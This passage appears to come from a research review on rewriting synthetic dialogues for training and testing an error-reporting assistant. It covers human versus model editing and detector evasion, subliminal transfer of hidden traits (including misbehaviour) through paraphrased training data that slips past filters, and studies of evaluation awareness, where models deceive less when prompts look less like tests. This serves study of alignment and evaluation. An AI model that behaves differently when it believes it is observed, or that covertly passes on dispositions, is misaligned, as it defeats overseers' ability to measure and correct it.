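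The reminder could also distort the measured effect of training. Suppose it raises the reporting rate from 10% to 30% in the original assistant and from 92% to 94% in the fine-tuned one. The measured gain from fine-tuning falls from 82 points to 64, even though the training hasn't changed.

The rewriter may even restore a source cue that the developer wanted to remove. If the generator often used words such as "trust" and "transparent" in the training dialogues, and the rewriter adds the same words to the test, the rewritten items will be closer to the training data in vocabulary than the originals were.

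A rewriter that makes Priya sound older might also change how the assistant treats her. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the perceived identity of the person prompting them. None of these experiments tested whether a shift like the one in the classifiers' predictions changes how an assistant behaves. A developer could check this by adding a few moral words to otherwise unchanged items.

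### What human editors change

Tripto and colleagues left open whether people could give model-written text a human style. Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beemo* with paid experts. They started with 2,187 prompts, each with a human-written answer, and had ten open-weights models generate one more answer per prompt. A team of 25 experienced editors, supervised by two lead editors, then revised the generated answers. This produced about 6,500 texts, made up of the human-written answers, the generated answers, and the expert-edited versions. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o also each edited every generated answer with three different prompts, which added about 13,100 texts.

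The editors had instructions to check facts, correct errors, remove invented claims, and improve style and flow. They could skip answers that needed no editing or too much. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of an answer, but the editors changed about 70% on average, compared with 60% for GPT-4o and 80% for Llama. Some editors said that rewriting a whole section was often easier than repairing it.

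Artemova and colleagues then tested how well detectors could tell each group from the human-written answers. The table shows four of the 33 detector configurations. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random generated or edited answer as more machine-like than a random human one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Compared with human-written answers | Binoculars | Log probability (Qwen2-7B) | MAGE | OpenAI RoBERTa-base |
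|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, unedited | 83.9% | 87.8% | 73.7% | 67.0% |
| Edited by experts | 61.2% | 78.0% | 64.1% | 49.1% |
| Edited by Llama 3.1 | 79.9% | 84.5% | 67.8% | 50.0% |
| Edited by GPT-4o | 78.2% | 81.3% | 65.4% | 50.0% |

The experts did better than the models at making text look human, but how much better depends heavily on the detector. The paper concludes that expert editing evades detection, whereas model-edited texts are unlikely to pass as human. The Binoculars results clearly fit this pattern, but with MAGE the two kinds of editing are only a few points apart, and the RoBERTa detector is no better than guessing on either. The log-probability detector still detects most of the expert-edited answers.

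The models also shortened the answers, from an average of 216 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 102 for Llama and 94 for GPT-4o, while the expert-edited answers averaged 184. Cuts as large as the models' almost certainly removed content, which would be unacceptable in a rewritten test.

*Beemo*'s instructions would also be wrong for a test of whether an assistant honestly reports its own mistakes. If the assistant had written $2.4 million instead of $4.2 million, an editor who followed them would correct the figure, leaving the assistant nothing to report. Editors of such a test need a list of the mistakes they must preserve.

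Later work supports the finding that human editing makes detection harder. In *LLMTrace* (2025), a collection of human, machine and mixed texts, the manually edited texts were the hardest of the mixed kinds for detectors. But text that evades a detector can still keep the generator's habits. In an experiment in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model-written drafts to match their personal style but removed only 23% of the 254 em dashes, even though many readers now associate em dashes with language models. Words such as "exploring" and "guiding" appeared 20 to 50 times in the drafts and at most once in comparable texts written without a model, but people only occasionally removed them.

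Professional editing also adds a style. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares academic papers by non-native English writers before and after professional editing. Editing reduced the rate at which the detector MAGE mistook the papers for machine text by 10.7 percentage points. But most detectors that rely on how predictable each word is rated the edited papers as more machine-like than the originals.

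### Choosing between people and models

Human editors cost much more than models. *Triospect* (2026) reports a cost of about $2,000 for five annotators to revise 250 texts, or $8 a text. They changed more than half of each text, replacing words, altering syntax and reordering sentences in equal proportion, and another annotator checked a tenth of the results for meaning. At that rate, revising 200 error-reporting dialogues would cost $1,600, but the actual cost would be higher because the dialogues have several turns and every dialogue needs checking. A model could rewrite all 200 for a few dollars at most, if the cost is close to the one cent per synthetic example that Banerjee and colleagues reported.

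How much a text changes depends more on the task than on who rewrites it. The students changed little in their own essays, while *Beemo*'s editors changed most of the text they received. Tripto and colleagues cite earlier work that found human paraphrases less similar to the source than machine paraphrases. In *Beemo*, both people and models changed more than they were instructed to, so a developer should measure how much each rewriter changed rather than rely on the instructions.

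Consistency is harder to judge. In *Beemo*, the amount of editing varied more from text to text for the models than for the experts, but in the essay experiment the models' changes had a common direction and the students' didn't. Direction matters more for a test score. If 20 editors have different habits, some will make the error easier to notice and others harder, and these effects will partly cancel out over 200 dialogues. A single model's habits affect every dialogue, so adding more dialogues won't cancel out their effect.

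A small team of human editors loses much of this advantage. Five editors from the same company may share habits such as removing repetition, avoiding the passive and putting the main request first. A single guideline can have the same effect as a single rewriter. Each editor should work on items from every group in the comparison. If one editor handled all the generated dialogues and another all the human-written ones, the developer couldn't separate the effect of the source from the effect of the editor.

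Hiring people also doesn't guarantee human editing. Abdulhai and colleagues discuss an analysis that classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews submitted to a major machine learning conference in 2026 as generated by language models. The conference had banned generated reviews, and senior colleagues could see the reviewers' names. The classifier may have made mistakes, but paid editors who work anonymously have less reputation at stake and more to gain from saving time. If an editor secretly uses a chat assistant, the rewrite comes from an unknown model, which might be the generator itself.

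*MixDetect* (2026) estimates which words in a text a model has edited and how heavily, which could help check whether human editors used a model. The estimate rises after further editing by a model, falls when people edit machine text, and hardly changes when people edit human text. If it rises after supposedly human editing, that would be a reason to ask the editor for drafts, but it would not prove misconduct.

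Human-written comparison items need similar care, because recent "human" text may have been written or edited with a model. Sourati and colleagues also examined about 778,000 stories, news articles and scientific abstracts published from 2018 onwards. Variance in writing complexity fell in all three collections after the release of ChatGPT, although the decline in the abstracts had begun earlier. Estimated model use predicted later changes in variance in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news articles. Text from before November 2022 is therefore safer if it suits the test.

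### One common rewriter for every item

The argument for using the same rewriter on every item is that it puts all groups into the same style. Rewriting only the generator's dialogues would mark them with the rewriter's habits, as in Armstrong's comparison of generated and human text. With a common rewriter, the style no longer has to differ between the groups, and some artifacts cancel out. Let $\delta$ be the difference in reporting rates that content alone would cause between the generator's dialogues and the human ones. Let $a_G$ and $a_H$ be the changes in the two rates that rewriter artifacts cause. If rewriting has removed the original differences in form, the difference that the developer observes is

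$$r'_G-r'_H=\delta+(a_G-a_H).$$

If the rewriter raises the error-reporting rate by five points in both groups, the observed difference is still $\delta$. The artifacts cancel only if they are equal, and the Reddit result gives reason to doubt that they are. Generated messages are usually polite and complete already, so they need much less rewriting than a human message such as "no the other chart. need it by 5". Suppose the rewriter's clearer wording raises the reporting rate by 15 points on the human dialogues and has no effect on the generated ones. A true difference of 30 points would then appear as 15, and the developer would underestimate how much the assistant depends on the generator's plots.

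Rewriting can give texts a uniform style that resembles model-generated text. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), a detector became worse at separating 936 model-generated texts from 936 human drafts as models rewrote more of the drafts. Its score on the scale used for *Beemo* was 93.5% with the original drafts. It fell to 88.1% when models had changed 20% to 40% of the words, to 82.3% at 40% to 60%, and to 77.7% at 60% to 80%.

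Shan and colleagues, whose collection supplied those texts, show that the resemblance is incomplete. Their classifier used only 14 features of style, such as lexical density and sentence length, and scored 0.98 out of 1 at separating model-edited human texts from generated ones. It scored 0.80 at separating the edited texts from human originals, while a detector designed to find model editing scored 0.97. Model-edited human writing is therefore recognisably different from both human and generated text. The researchers did not have the models edit generated text, so their results don't show whether one rewriter would give human and generated texts the same style. A developer has to check that by training a source classifier on rewritten texts of both kinds.

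Passing every item through the same rewriter helps test whether the assistant relies on this generator's particular wording. But even if the styles match perfectly, the test is a poor predictor of how the assistant will behave with real users, because none of the items read like real users' messages any more.

Rewriting test dialogues with a model can hide an assistant's failures on human-written text. Suppose the assistant has learned to report errors in dialogues that read like any language model's writing. It reports 92% of the errors in the generator's dialogues and 55% in comparable human-written ones. After a model rewrites both sets, the rates are 88% and 86%. From the rewritten sets alone, a developer might conclude that the assistant reports errors reliably whatever the source, even though it misses nearly half of them in the original human dialogues. The developer will see the rise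 from 55% to 86% only by also running those originals. The rise could mean that the assistant responds to model-like prose or that the rewriter made the errors easier to spot.

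## Rewriting training data and the transfer of the rewriter's traits

The developer could instead have the 2,000 training dialogues rewritten and leave the 200 test dialogues unchanged. The rewriter then can't damage the test items, and if it removes the generator's style from the training dialogues, the two sets no longer match in wording. But the assistant learns from the training dialogues, so the rewriter can change how the assistant behaves.

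### Reading a rewrite and learning from it

Testing an assistant on an item does not change its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A bad rewrite of the item can make the score misleading, but the developer can always go back to the original.

Fine-tuning changes the weights. For a prompt *x* and a rewritten answer *y*, it adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

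where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Each word that the rewriter chose is now a word that the assistant learns to choose in that position, and the new weights are in use in every later conversation, whatever its subject. Some of what the assistant picks up this way is visible in the text, such as the added adjectives and lost pronouns of model editing. It may also pick up traits of the rewriter that no reader could find there.

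### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of a teacher model by training on the teacher's output, even though that output has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2025, in an experiment recounted in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). They told a teacher in its system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that it loved owls, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed outputs that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student, which had started as the same model, on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

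Computer code and worked solutions to mathematics problems also transmitted traits. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to misbehave broadly and had it generate number sequences. Students trained on those sequences misbehaved too, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a rewriter can pass on a trait through its rewrites. A rewriter has less freedom than a model that invents number sequences, because it has to express a given meaning in ordinary sentences.

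### The paraphrase experiment

Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as microscopes and software updates. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from OpenAI, was both teacher and student. The trait-bearing teacher had a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, thought about that animal all the time and should fill its answers with that love. The neutral teacher had no system prompt. Both received the same strict instruction to paraphrase each sentence faithfully without adding their own views, and each produced 15 or 16 paraphrases per sentence.

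GPT-4o-mini then scored the fidelity of every paraphrase from 0 to 1, and Gisler and colleagues discarded those that scored 0.95 or less. They also discarded any paraphrase containing a word linked to the animal, such as "ocean", "dive" or "fin" for dolphins.

For each teacher, they fine-tuned a student on 10,000 pairs of prompt and paraphrase, going through the data ten times. They then asked the student 50 questions about its favourite animal and sampled 200 answers to each. The table shows how often the answers named the animal in question.

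| Animal | No fine-tuning | Neutral paraphraser | Trait-bearing paraphraser | Effect of the trait, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | +19.1 (12.3 to 25.9) |
| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | +11.1 (5.4 to 16.9) |
| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | +3.6 (−1.1 to 8.2) |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | +2.6 (1.0 to 4.3) |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | +2.1 (0.3 to 4.0) |

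The effect is large for dolphins and eagles, small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. The wolf result (p = 0.026) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five animals. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used a different paraphrasing instruction, teachers with a preference for dogs or flies had no significant effect.

The results differ between animals partly because the animals started at different rates. The share of answers naming wolves rose from 3.4% to 5.5%, which is proportionally as large an increase as the one for dolphins.

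The intervals in the table reflect variation between questions. They leave out variation between repetitions of the whole experiment, which can be considerable. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that, in experiments with number sequences, the strength of the effect depended much more on the random seed used to generate the data than on the training seed. A new set of paraphrases might therefore give rather different figures.

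### Sentences that contradict the trait

Gisler and colleagues also had Claude write 1,000 sentences hostile to dolphins and 1,000 hostile to eagles. One describes a dolphin's appearance as bloated and displeasing. Each teacher paraphrased the sentences hostile to the animal it loved.

The trait transferred through these hostile sentences about as strongly as before, with an effect of 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. When the neutral teacher paraphrased the same sentences, the student's preferences hardly changed, so frequent mention of dolphins doesn't explain the result.

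The teachers might have softened the insults when paraphrasing them. The first judge accepted only 54% of these paraphrases from the dolphin-loving teacher and 39% from the eagle-loving one, compared with about 84% for unrelated sentences. To check what the first judge had missed, Gisler and colleagues had a second judge, GPT-5-mini, rescore 4,000 paraphrases for each teacher and dataset. It rejected between 1% and 2% of those the first judge had accepted.

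Among the rejected paraphrases, the researchers found seven by the dolphin-loving teacher and two by the eagle-loving teacher that softened or reversed the sentiment. One changed a sentence about "reallocating dolphin budgets" into a recommendation to redirect funds towards dolphins. Seven is about 0.3% of the number of accepted paraphrases, which seems far too few to produce an 18-point effect.

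However, both judges were language models, and people did not check the fidelity of a full sample. Both judges could have missed a slight difference in tone. In the paraphrases of unrelated sentences, for example, the dolphin-loving teacher used the word "enjoy" eight times and its neutral counterpart used it once, while the eagle-loving teacher used it nine times and its neutral counterpart never did. Among thousands of words, some gaps this large will arise by chance, and Gisler and colleagues did not test them for significance.

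### Why the comparison needs a neutral paraphraser

Comparing the trained student with the original model would exaggerate the effect, because fine-tuning on paraphrases shifts preferences even when the paraphraser has no planted trait. The student's total change is the sum of two parts:

$$r_{\text{trait}}-r_{\text{original}}=(r_{\text{neutral}}-r_{\text{original}})+(r_{\text{trait}}-r_{\text{neutral}}),$$

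where *r* is the share of answers that name the animal. For elephants, the total change of 5.4 points consists of 2.8 points that also occurred with the neutral paraphraser and 2.6 that came from the trait. More than half of the apparent transfer was a by-product of the procedure. For eagles, the by-product was 5.3 points out of 16.5.

The neutral paraphraser is the right control because it differs from the trait-bearing one only in lacking the trait prompt. Both are GPT-4.1 nano, both paraphrase the same sentences under the same instruction, and their outputs go through the same filters and training. Any habit of GPT-4.1 nano's prose is therefore present in both datasets and can't explain a difference between the students. The match could be closer, since one teacher had an emotional system prompt and the other had none. A teacher prompted to love a different animal would show whether the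 student acquires the particular preference or only reacts to data from a teacher with an emotional prompt.

This control is possible because the researchers could remove the prompt that produced the trait. A developer who has a commercial model rewrite training dialogues can't remove the traits its maker trained into it, so there is no neutral version to compare against. The closest substitute is to have an unrelated model rewrite the same dialogues, train another copy of the assistant on those, and check whether the two copies behave alike.

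### A single direction inside the model

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (June 2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues replicated the paraphrase effect with a different model and traced it to a specific internal change. Their teacher and student were both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. A teacher with a preference for tigers paraphrased Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. The researchers filtered out references to tigers with a word match and then a judge model, but the student still acquired the preference.

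A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to this internal state to push the model towards some behaviour. If *h* is the state, *v* the vector and $\alpha$ the strength of the push, steering replaces *h* with $h+\alpha v$.

Blank and colleagues calculated one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

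$$v_{\text{teacher}}=E_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big],$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=E_x\big[h_1(s_{\text{neutral}},x)-h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big].$$

Here $h_0$ is the internal state of the original model, $h_1$ is that of the fine-tuned student, *s* is the system prompt, and the average is over many prompts *x*. The teacher's vector measures how the trait prompt changes the model's state, and the student's vector measures how fine-tuning changes it. In the main experiments, which used number sequences, the two vectors pointed in similar directions.

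The researchers then tested whether the vectors cause the effect. Adding the student's vector to the original model, without any training, made it express the preference. Removing the same vector from the fine-tuned student eliminated more than half of the preference. When they removed the teacher's vector from the teacher while it wrote the data, the data transmitted almost nothing. When they instead removed the system prompt and steered the teacher with the vector, the data transmitted the trait. Blank and colleagues report the same pattern for the tiger paraphrases.

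This suggests how a faithful paraphrase can carry a preference. Pushing the model's state in the tiger direction changes the odds of many words at once. The filters remove the words related to tigers, but other words are affected only because of how this model happens to store information. For example, the push might make "rapid" a little more likely than "quick". A student with the same original weights can reproduce these incidental word preferences by shifting its own state in the same direction, which also makes it name tigers. In a model with different weights, a preference for "rapid" is not linked to tigers in this way.

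In one of the two main models, the vector accounted for only part of the preference. The researchers also varied the layers and strengths across the paraphrase tests, which makes it easier to find a vector that works. They studied only one trait in paraphrases.

The vectors may still help explain why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't. In tests of 16 animals on the model Qwen2.5-7B, those that steering could easily make the model prefer were mostly the ones whose preferences transferred through number sequences (a rank correlation of 0.75). Preferences did not transfer for four animals that steering could not make the model prefer at all. Nobody has checked whether a difference in steerability explains why GPT-4.1 nano acquired a preference for dolphins more readily than for owls.

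### How far the result extends

A disposition to report one's own errors is a more complicated trait than a favourite animal. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that a teacher prompted with a more complex bias, the claim that AI is superior to humans, did not pass it on through number sequences. But some broader traits do transfer. Blank and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher with a pirate persona, and the student introduced itself as Captain Jack. Cloud and colleagues found that misbehaviour can transfer too. These two results make it plausible that a disposition such as honesty could also transfer, although the experiments don't test this.

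Transfer is much more reliable when teacher and student share their original weights. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) restricts its main experiments to such pairs for this reason. Blank and colleagues trained students on number sequences from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a preference for cats. A student of the same size and origin named cats 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. For students of four other sizes from the same Qwen family, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Swapping data between Qwen and OLMo, a model from a different developer, produced no transfer either.

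Other results are less clear-cut. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found weak transfer between different base models. They also review a related effect in which a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions pass its trait to an unrelated model. Later analyses attribute that effect to faint traces of the trait's meaning in the answers, which judge models and people can often spot. If those analyses are right, an unrelated rewriter passes on its traits mainly through changes of meaning, which a fidelity check has some chance of catching.

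Even when teacher and student share weights, traits transfer inconsistently. *Subliminal Steering* reports meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1 with number sequences, although Blank and colleagues found it in the same model with paraphrases.

The fine-tuning method also affects how strongly a student picks up the teacher's traits. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on whose size is set by its rank. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student trained with the smallest possible add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained.

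Nief and colleagues reported that transfer peaks at middle ranks and concluded that transfer is an artifact of LoRA. When Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each rank, the peak disappeared and transfer declined as rank increased. They also found that full fine-tuning can transfer a trait, but needs vastly more data. A developer who fine-tunes an assistant with LoRA on a few thousand dialogues is therefore more exposed to trait transfer.

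A transferred trait may also show only in certain contexts, much like the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

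Paraphrasing the student's task prompts, so that their wording differs from the prompts the teacher answered, also weakened transfer in experiments by Schrodi and colleagues (2025), according to Gisler and colleagues. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal in number sequences to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. It isn't known whether divergence tokens also matter in paraphrases.

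Gisler and colleagues trained their student models on the teacher's own prompts, each containing the paraphrasing instruction and the source sentence, so the students were learning to paraphrase. The error-reporting assistant's training example would contain only Priya's conversation and the rewritten reply, not the rewriter's instruction. Given the finding on prompts, that mismatch should weaken the transfer, and the 19 points for dolphins may well overstate the risk. The Llama experiment started from an ordinary set of instructions and answers, which looks closer to what a developer would do.

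### Choosing a rewriter of training data

On this evidence, the most dangerous rewriter is a modified copy of the model that the developer is about to train, because it has the same original weights but also a trait that the model lacks. A developer could easily create this situation by using last month's version of the assistant, already fine-tuned to report errors, to rewrite this month's dialogues. If the new assistant then reports errors in natural text, it may have picked up that disposition from the rewriter rather than from anything the dialogues depict. It could also pick up any bad habits of the old version.

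The same caution applies to the system prompt, which should describe the task and leave out character and values. A prompt such as "You are a scrupulously honest editor who values transparency above all" might be chosen to get faithful rewrites. But if the rewriter and the assistant share their original weights, the rewritten data could pass those traits to the assistant, just as a teacher model told that it loves dolphins could pass on that preference.

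An unmodified copy of the assistant's starting model, with no system prompt, has no planted trait to pass on, but the neutral paraphraser it corresponds to still moved some preferences by a few points. A model from a different family is the better choice, since hidden transfer between families is weak or absent in most experiments. Two products with different names can be fine-tuned versions of the same open model, so the developer should check what each model was built from.

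Human editors share no weights with the assistant, so the wording they supply shouldn't cause this kind of transfer, but any generated phrases they leave in place still could. At the $8 a text that *Triospect* reports, 2,000 dialogues would cost at least $16,000.

Checking the content of rewritten text can miss traits passed on by the rewriter. The dolphin paraphrases had all passed a fidelity threshold of 0.95 and a keyword filter, and most had also passed a second judge. Developers also can't rely on rewriting to clean up a suspect dataset. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a planted trait can remain after another model has paraphrased every sample. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced which data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. For the error-reporting assistant, the developer would run the rewriter through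 the error-reporting test before using it on the training data.

A newer method examines the dataset instead. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the system prompt *s* that makes the answers in a dataset *D* most probable under the original model $\theta_0$:

$$\min_s\; E_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[-\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x,s)\big].$$

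If a prompted copy of the model wrote the data, the best solution is, in theory, the prompt that copy was given. Searching through all possible prompts is impossible, so the method first finds a block of numbers that works as a prompt, then asks the model to put it into words. It builds the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best fit the data. On number sequences from teacher models that favored a particular animal, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named that animal.

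The method sometimes identified the teacher's trait even when the student had not acquired it. Such a result is still a useful warning, because Hu and colleagues got some of those students to acquire the trait by changing the training. The main tests used number sequences from a prompted copy of the same model, so it is unclear how well the method would work on rewritten dialogues or with a rewriter from another model family.

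Using several rewriters offers some protection. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a technique for developers who have several datasets for the same task, only a minority of which carry a hidden trait. The technique keeps the trait from showing in the output, although a model trained on one of the affected datasets still learns it. Rewriting the dialogues with three or four unrelated models would provide such a collection. The developer could also train a separate copy of the assistant on each version. If all the copies report errors at similar rates on natural text, one rewriter's traits are unlikely to be the reason.

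## What happens when test prompts are rewritten

Several groups have rewritten tests instead of training data and measured the result. Most wanted to hide from the model that it was taking a test, which was not the purpose of the developer of the error-reporting assistant.

A model has evaluation awareness if it can distinguish tests from ordinary use, called deployment. Such a model might behave better in tests than in deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often included remarks that it was being tested.

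A test cue, a feature that suggests a test, differs from a source cue. In Priya's dialogue, the generator's stock phrases are source cues. The test cues might include the single glaring error in an otherwise flawless exchange, with the correct figure in plain view. Paraphrasing the dialogue with another model would remove the stock phrases, but the scene would look just as staged. If typos and slang were added, the dialogue would look more like real use, but the plot would still be the one the generator uses most.

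Test cues matter if the model infers from them that someone may be checking its behaviour, while source cues matter even without that inference if fine-tuning has tied a behaviour to them. Rewriting a prompt usually changes both kinds of cue, so a change in score does not show which kind the model was using.

### Choosing rewrites with a probe

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, rewrote 371 role-play items to look like ordinary requests. In each item, the model plays a character in an awkward situation, usually with a reason to lie, and somebody questions the character. In one, an employee has missed a deadline and fears a bad performance review, and the manager asks why the project is late. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write seven new versions of each item and a linear probe to choose among them.

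A linear probe reads a model's internal activity by means of one fixed list of numbers, which represents a direction in the model's internal state, much like a steering vector. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built this one from Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model pairs of texts asking whether it was aware of undergoing an evaluation. The two texts in a pair were identical except for the answer at the end, which was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probe *v* is the difference between the model's average internal states for the two answers. A prompt *x* with *T* tokens gets the score

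$$m(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t(x)\cdot v,$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the model's internal state at token *t*. Xiong and colleagues treated a higher score as a sign that the prompt looked more like ordinary use, and for each item they kept the rewrite with the highest score. Six models then answered the original and the rewritten items. A judge model, o4-mini, compared each answer with an honest and a deceptive reference answer and labelled it honest, deceptive or a refusal. The table gives the percentages before and after rewriting, calculated from the paper's counts.

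| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 → 19.7 | 63.2 → 39.7 | 22.2 → 40.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5 → 38.0 | 55.3 → 26.1 | 38.3 → 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.2 → 19.4 | 90.6 → 55.0 | 3.2 → 25.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7 → 13.5 | 92.4 → 69.7 | 1.9 → 16.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 13.2 → 14.6 | 78.4 → 75.7 | 8.4 → 9.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.7 → 22.4 | 94.3 → 55.1 | 0.0 → 22.4 |

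On average, honest answers rose by 12.63 percentage points and refusals by 12.82, while deceptive answers fell by 25.49. The smallest model hardly changed.

In Xiong and colleagues' results, models deceived less when the prompts looked less like a test. This runs counter to their warning that benchmarks make models look more trustworthy than they are. It fits better with the paper's conclusion that adversarial tests may make models look less trustworthy than they are.

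### From playing a liar to advising one

Xiong and colleagues attribute these changes to style, arguing that the rewrites preserved meaning. They used a language model and some manual checks to discard rewrites that changed the intent. But the rewrites in their own examples change the task.

In one item, the model plays an employee who wants to spread false rumours about Emily, a rival for a promotion. A colleague asks whether it is true that Emily has been missing deadlines. In the rewrite, the user is competing with Emily and asks the model what to say to make her look bad without being obvious. This changes the task from writing a line of fictional dialogue to helping the user harm what appears to be a real colleague. The rewrite also omits that the rumours are false.

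The instructions told the rewriter to put the scenario in the narrator's own voice and end with a question such as "what should I say when ...?" Any rewriter that followed them would ask the model for advice instead of having it act in the scenario, so the change was systematic.

Rewriting the prompt changed the result for the item about the missed deadline. In character, Claude blamed unexpected technical problems, and the judge labelled the answer deceptive. After the rewrite, Claude advised the user to take responsibility, and the judge labelled the answer honest. The label can change like this without Claude having become more honest, because Claude was playing a character only in the first answer.

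The judge's categories fit advice badly. An answer counted as honest if it admitted the mistake directly, and could count as a refusal if it discussed honesty instead of answering. Claude suggested a frank admission and then explained why honesty works better, so either label would have been reasonable.

In an earlier version of the paper, which used five rewrites per item, Claude's deceptive answers fell by 28 points, close to the 29 in the later version. But refusals rose by 21 points and honest answers by only 7, whereas in the later version honest answers rose by more than 31 points and refusals fell slightly. The judge may have classified similar advice differently in the two versions, so the fall in deceptive answers is more reliable than the split between honest answers and refusals.

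The same kind of rewrite would ruin the error-reporting test. If Priya asked what to tell the board about her own mistake, the assistant could give honest advice without having any error of its own to report.

### What the random-rewrite control measured

As a control, Xiong and colleagues perturbed sentences at random, without using the probe to select the result. Of these control prompts, 15.1% scored above the threshold for ordinary use, about the same as the originals (14.8%), so random changes to a text do not raise the probe score. In the version with five rewrites, 26.4% of the selected rewrites scored above the threshold.

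The existing control covers only probe scores, so it can't show what changed the models' answers. A more useful control would give the six models a rewrite chosen at random from the seven. If deception fell by as much as before, using the probe to choose rewrites would have contributed little, and the likely cause would be something all the rewrites share, such as the switch from acting to advising.

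Nearly three quarters of the selected rewrites still counted as test-like under the threshold, yet deception fell sharply in most models. Making the prompts' style somewhat less test-like might be enough to change behaviour, but changing the task might also have this effect.

Xiong and colleagues also found that larger gains in probe score correlated with more changes from deception to honesty or refusal, particularly in Llama, Gemini and Claude. The same two explanations apply to this correlation, because the rewrites that most thoroughly turned a role-play into a personal request probably raised the probe score the most.

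The earlier version combines the probe and the behaviour in a measure called awareness elasticity. For model *m*, it is

$$\text{elasticity}_m=\frac{\Delta D_m}{\Delta \text{Probe}},$$

where $\Delta D_m$ is the fall in the number of deceptive answers and $\Delta\text{Probe}$ is the average gain in probe score. Only Llama's internal activity goes into the probe, so the denominator is the same for all six models, and the measure ranks them exactly as the fall in deception does. It provides no evidence about whether Claude or GPT-4.1 took the original prompts for tests.

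### Detecting a test or detecting its layout

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines what probes of this general kind respond to. Researchers often train them to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, and users' messages don't, so a probe can separate the two by layout alone.

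Devbunova therefore varied layout and purpose independently, using four groups of prompts. The first came from three standard benchmarks and the second from real conversations with a chatbot. For the third, the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the users' messages as benchmark questions. The fourth consisted of opening lines from a test of dialogue reasoning, which are test prompts in free form. Devbunova trained a standard probe on the first two groups only, with 1,076 prompts of similar length in each, and a second probe on all four, a method the paper calls paired training. Both probes used the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as input. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

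| Prompts | Purpose | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe responded to layout and almost not at all to tone. It classified nearly all the users' messages as tests when they were in benchmark format, and it missed every test in free form. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the users' messages in formal academic prose without changing their layout, the probe classified about 0% of them as tests.

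An error in the rewriting at first concealed part of this effect. DeepSeek-V3 was instructed not to include solutions, but some of its benchmark-style rewrites contained material from an answer, such as a completed "Answer:" field, which would have given the answer away in a test of knowledge. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed this material, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

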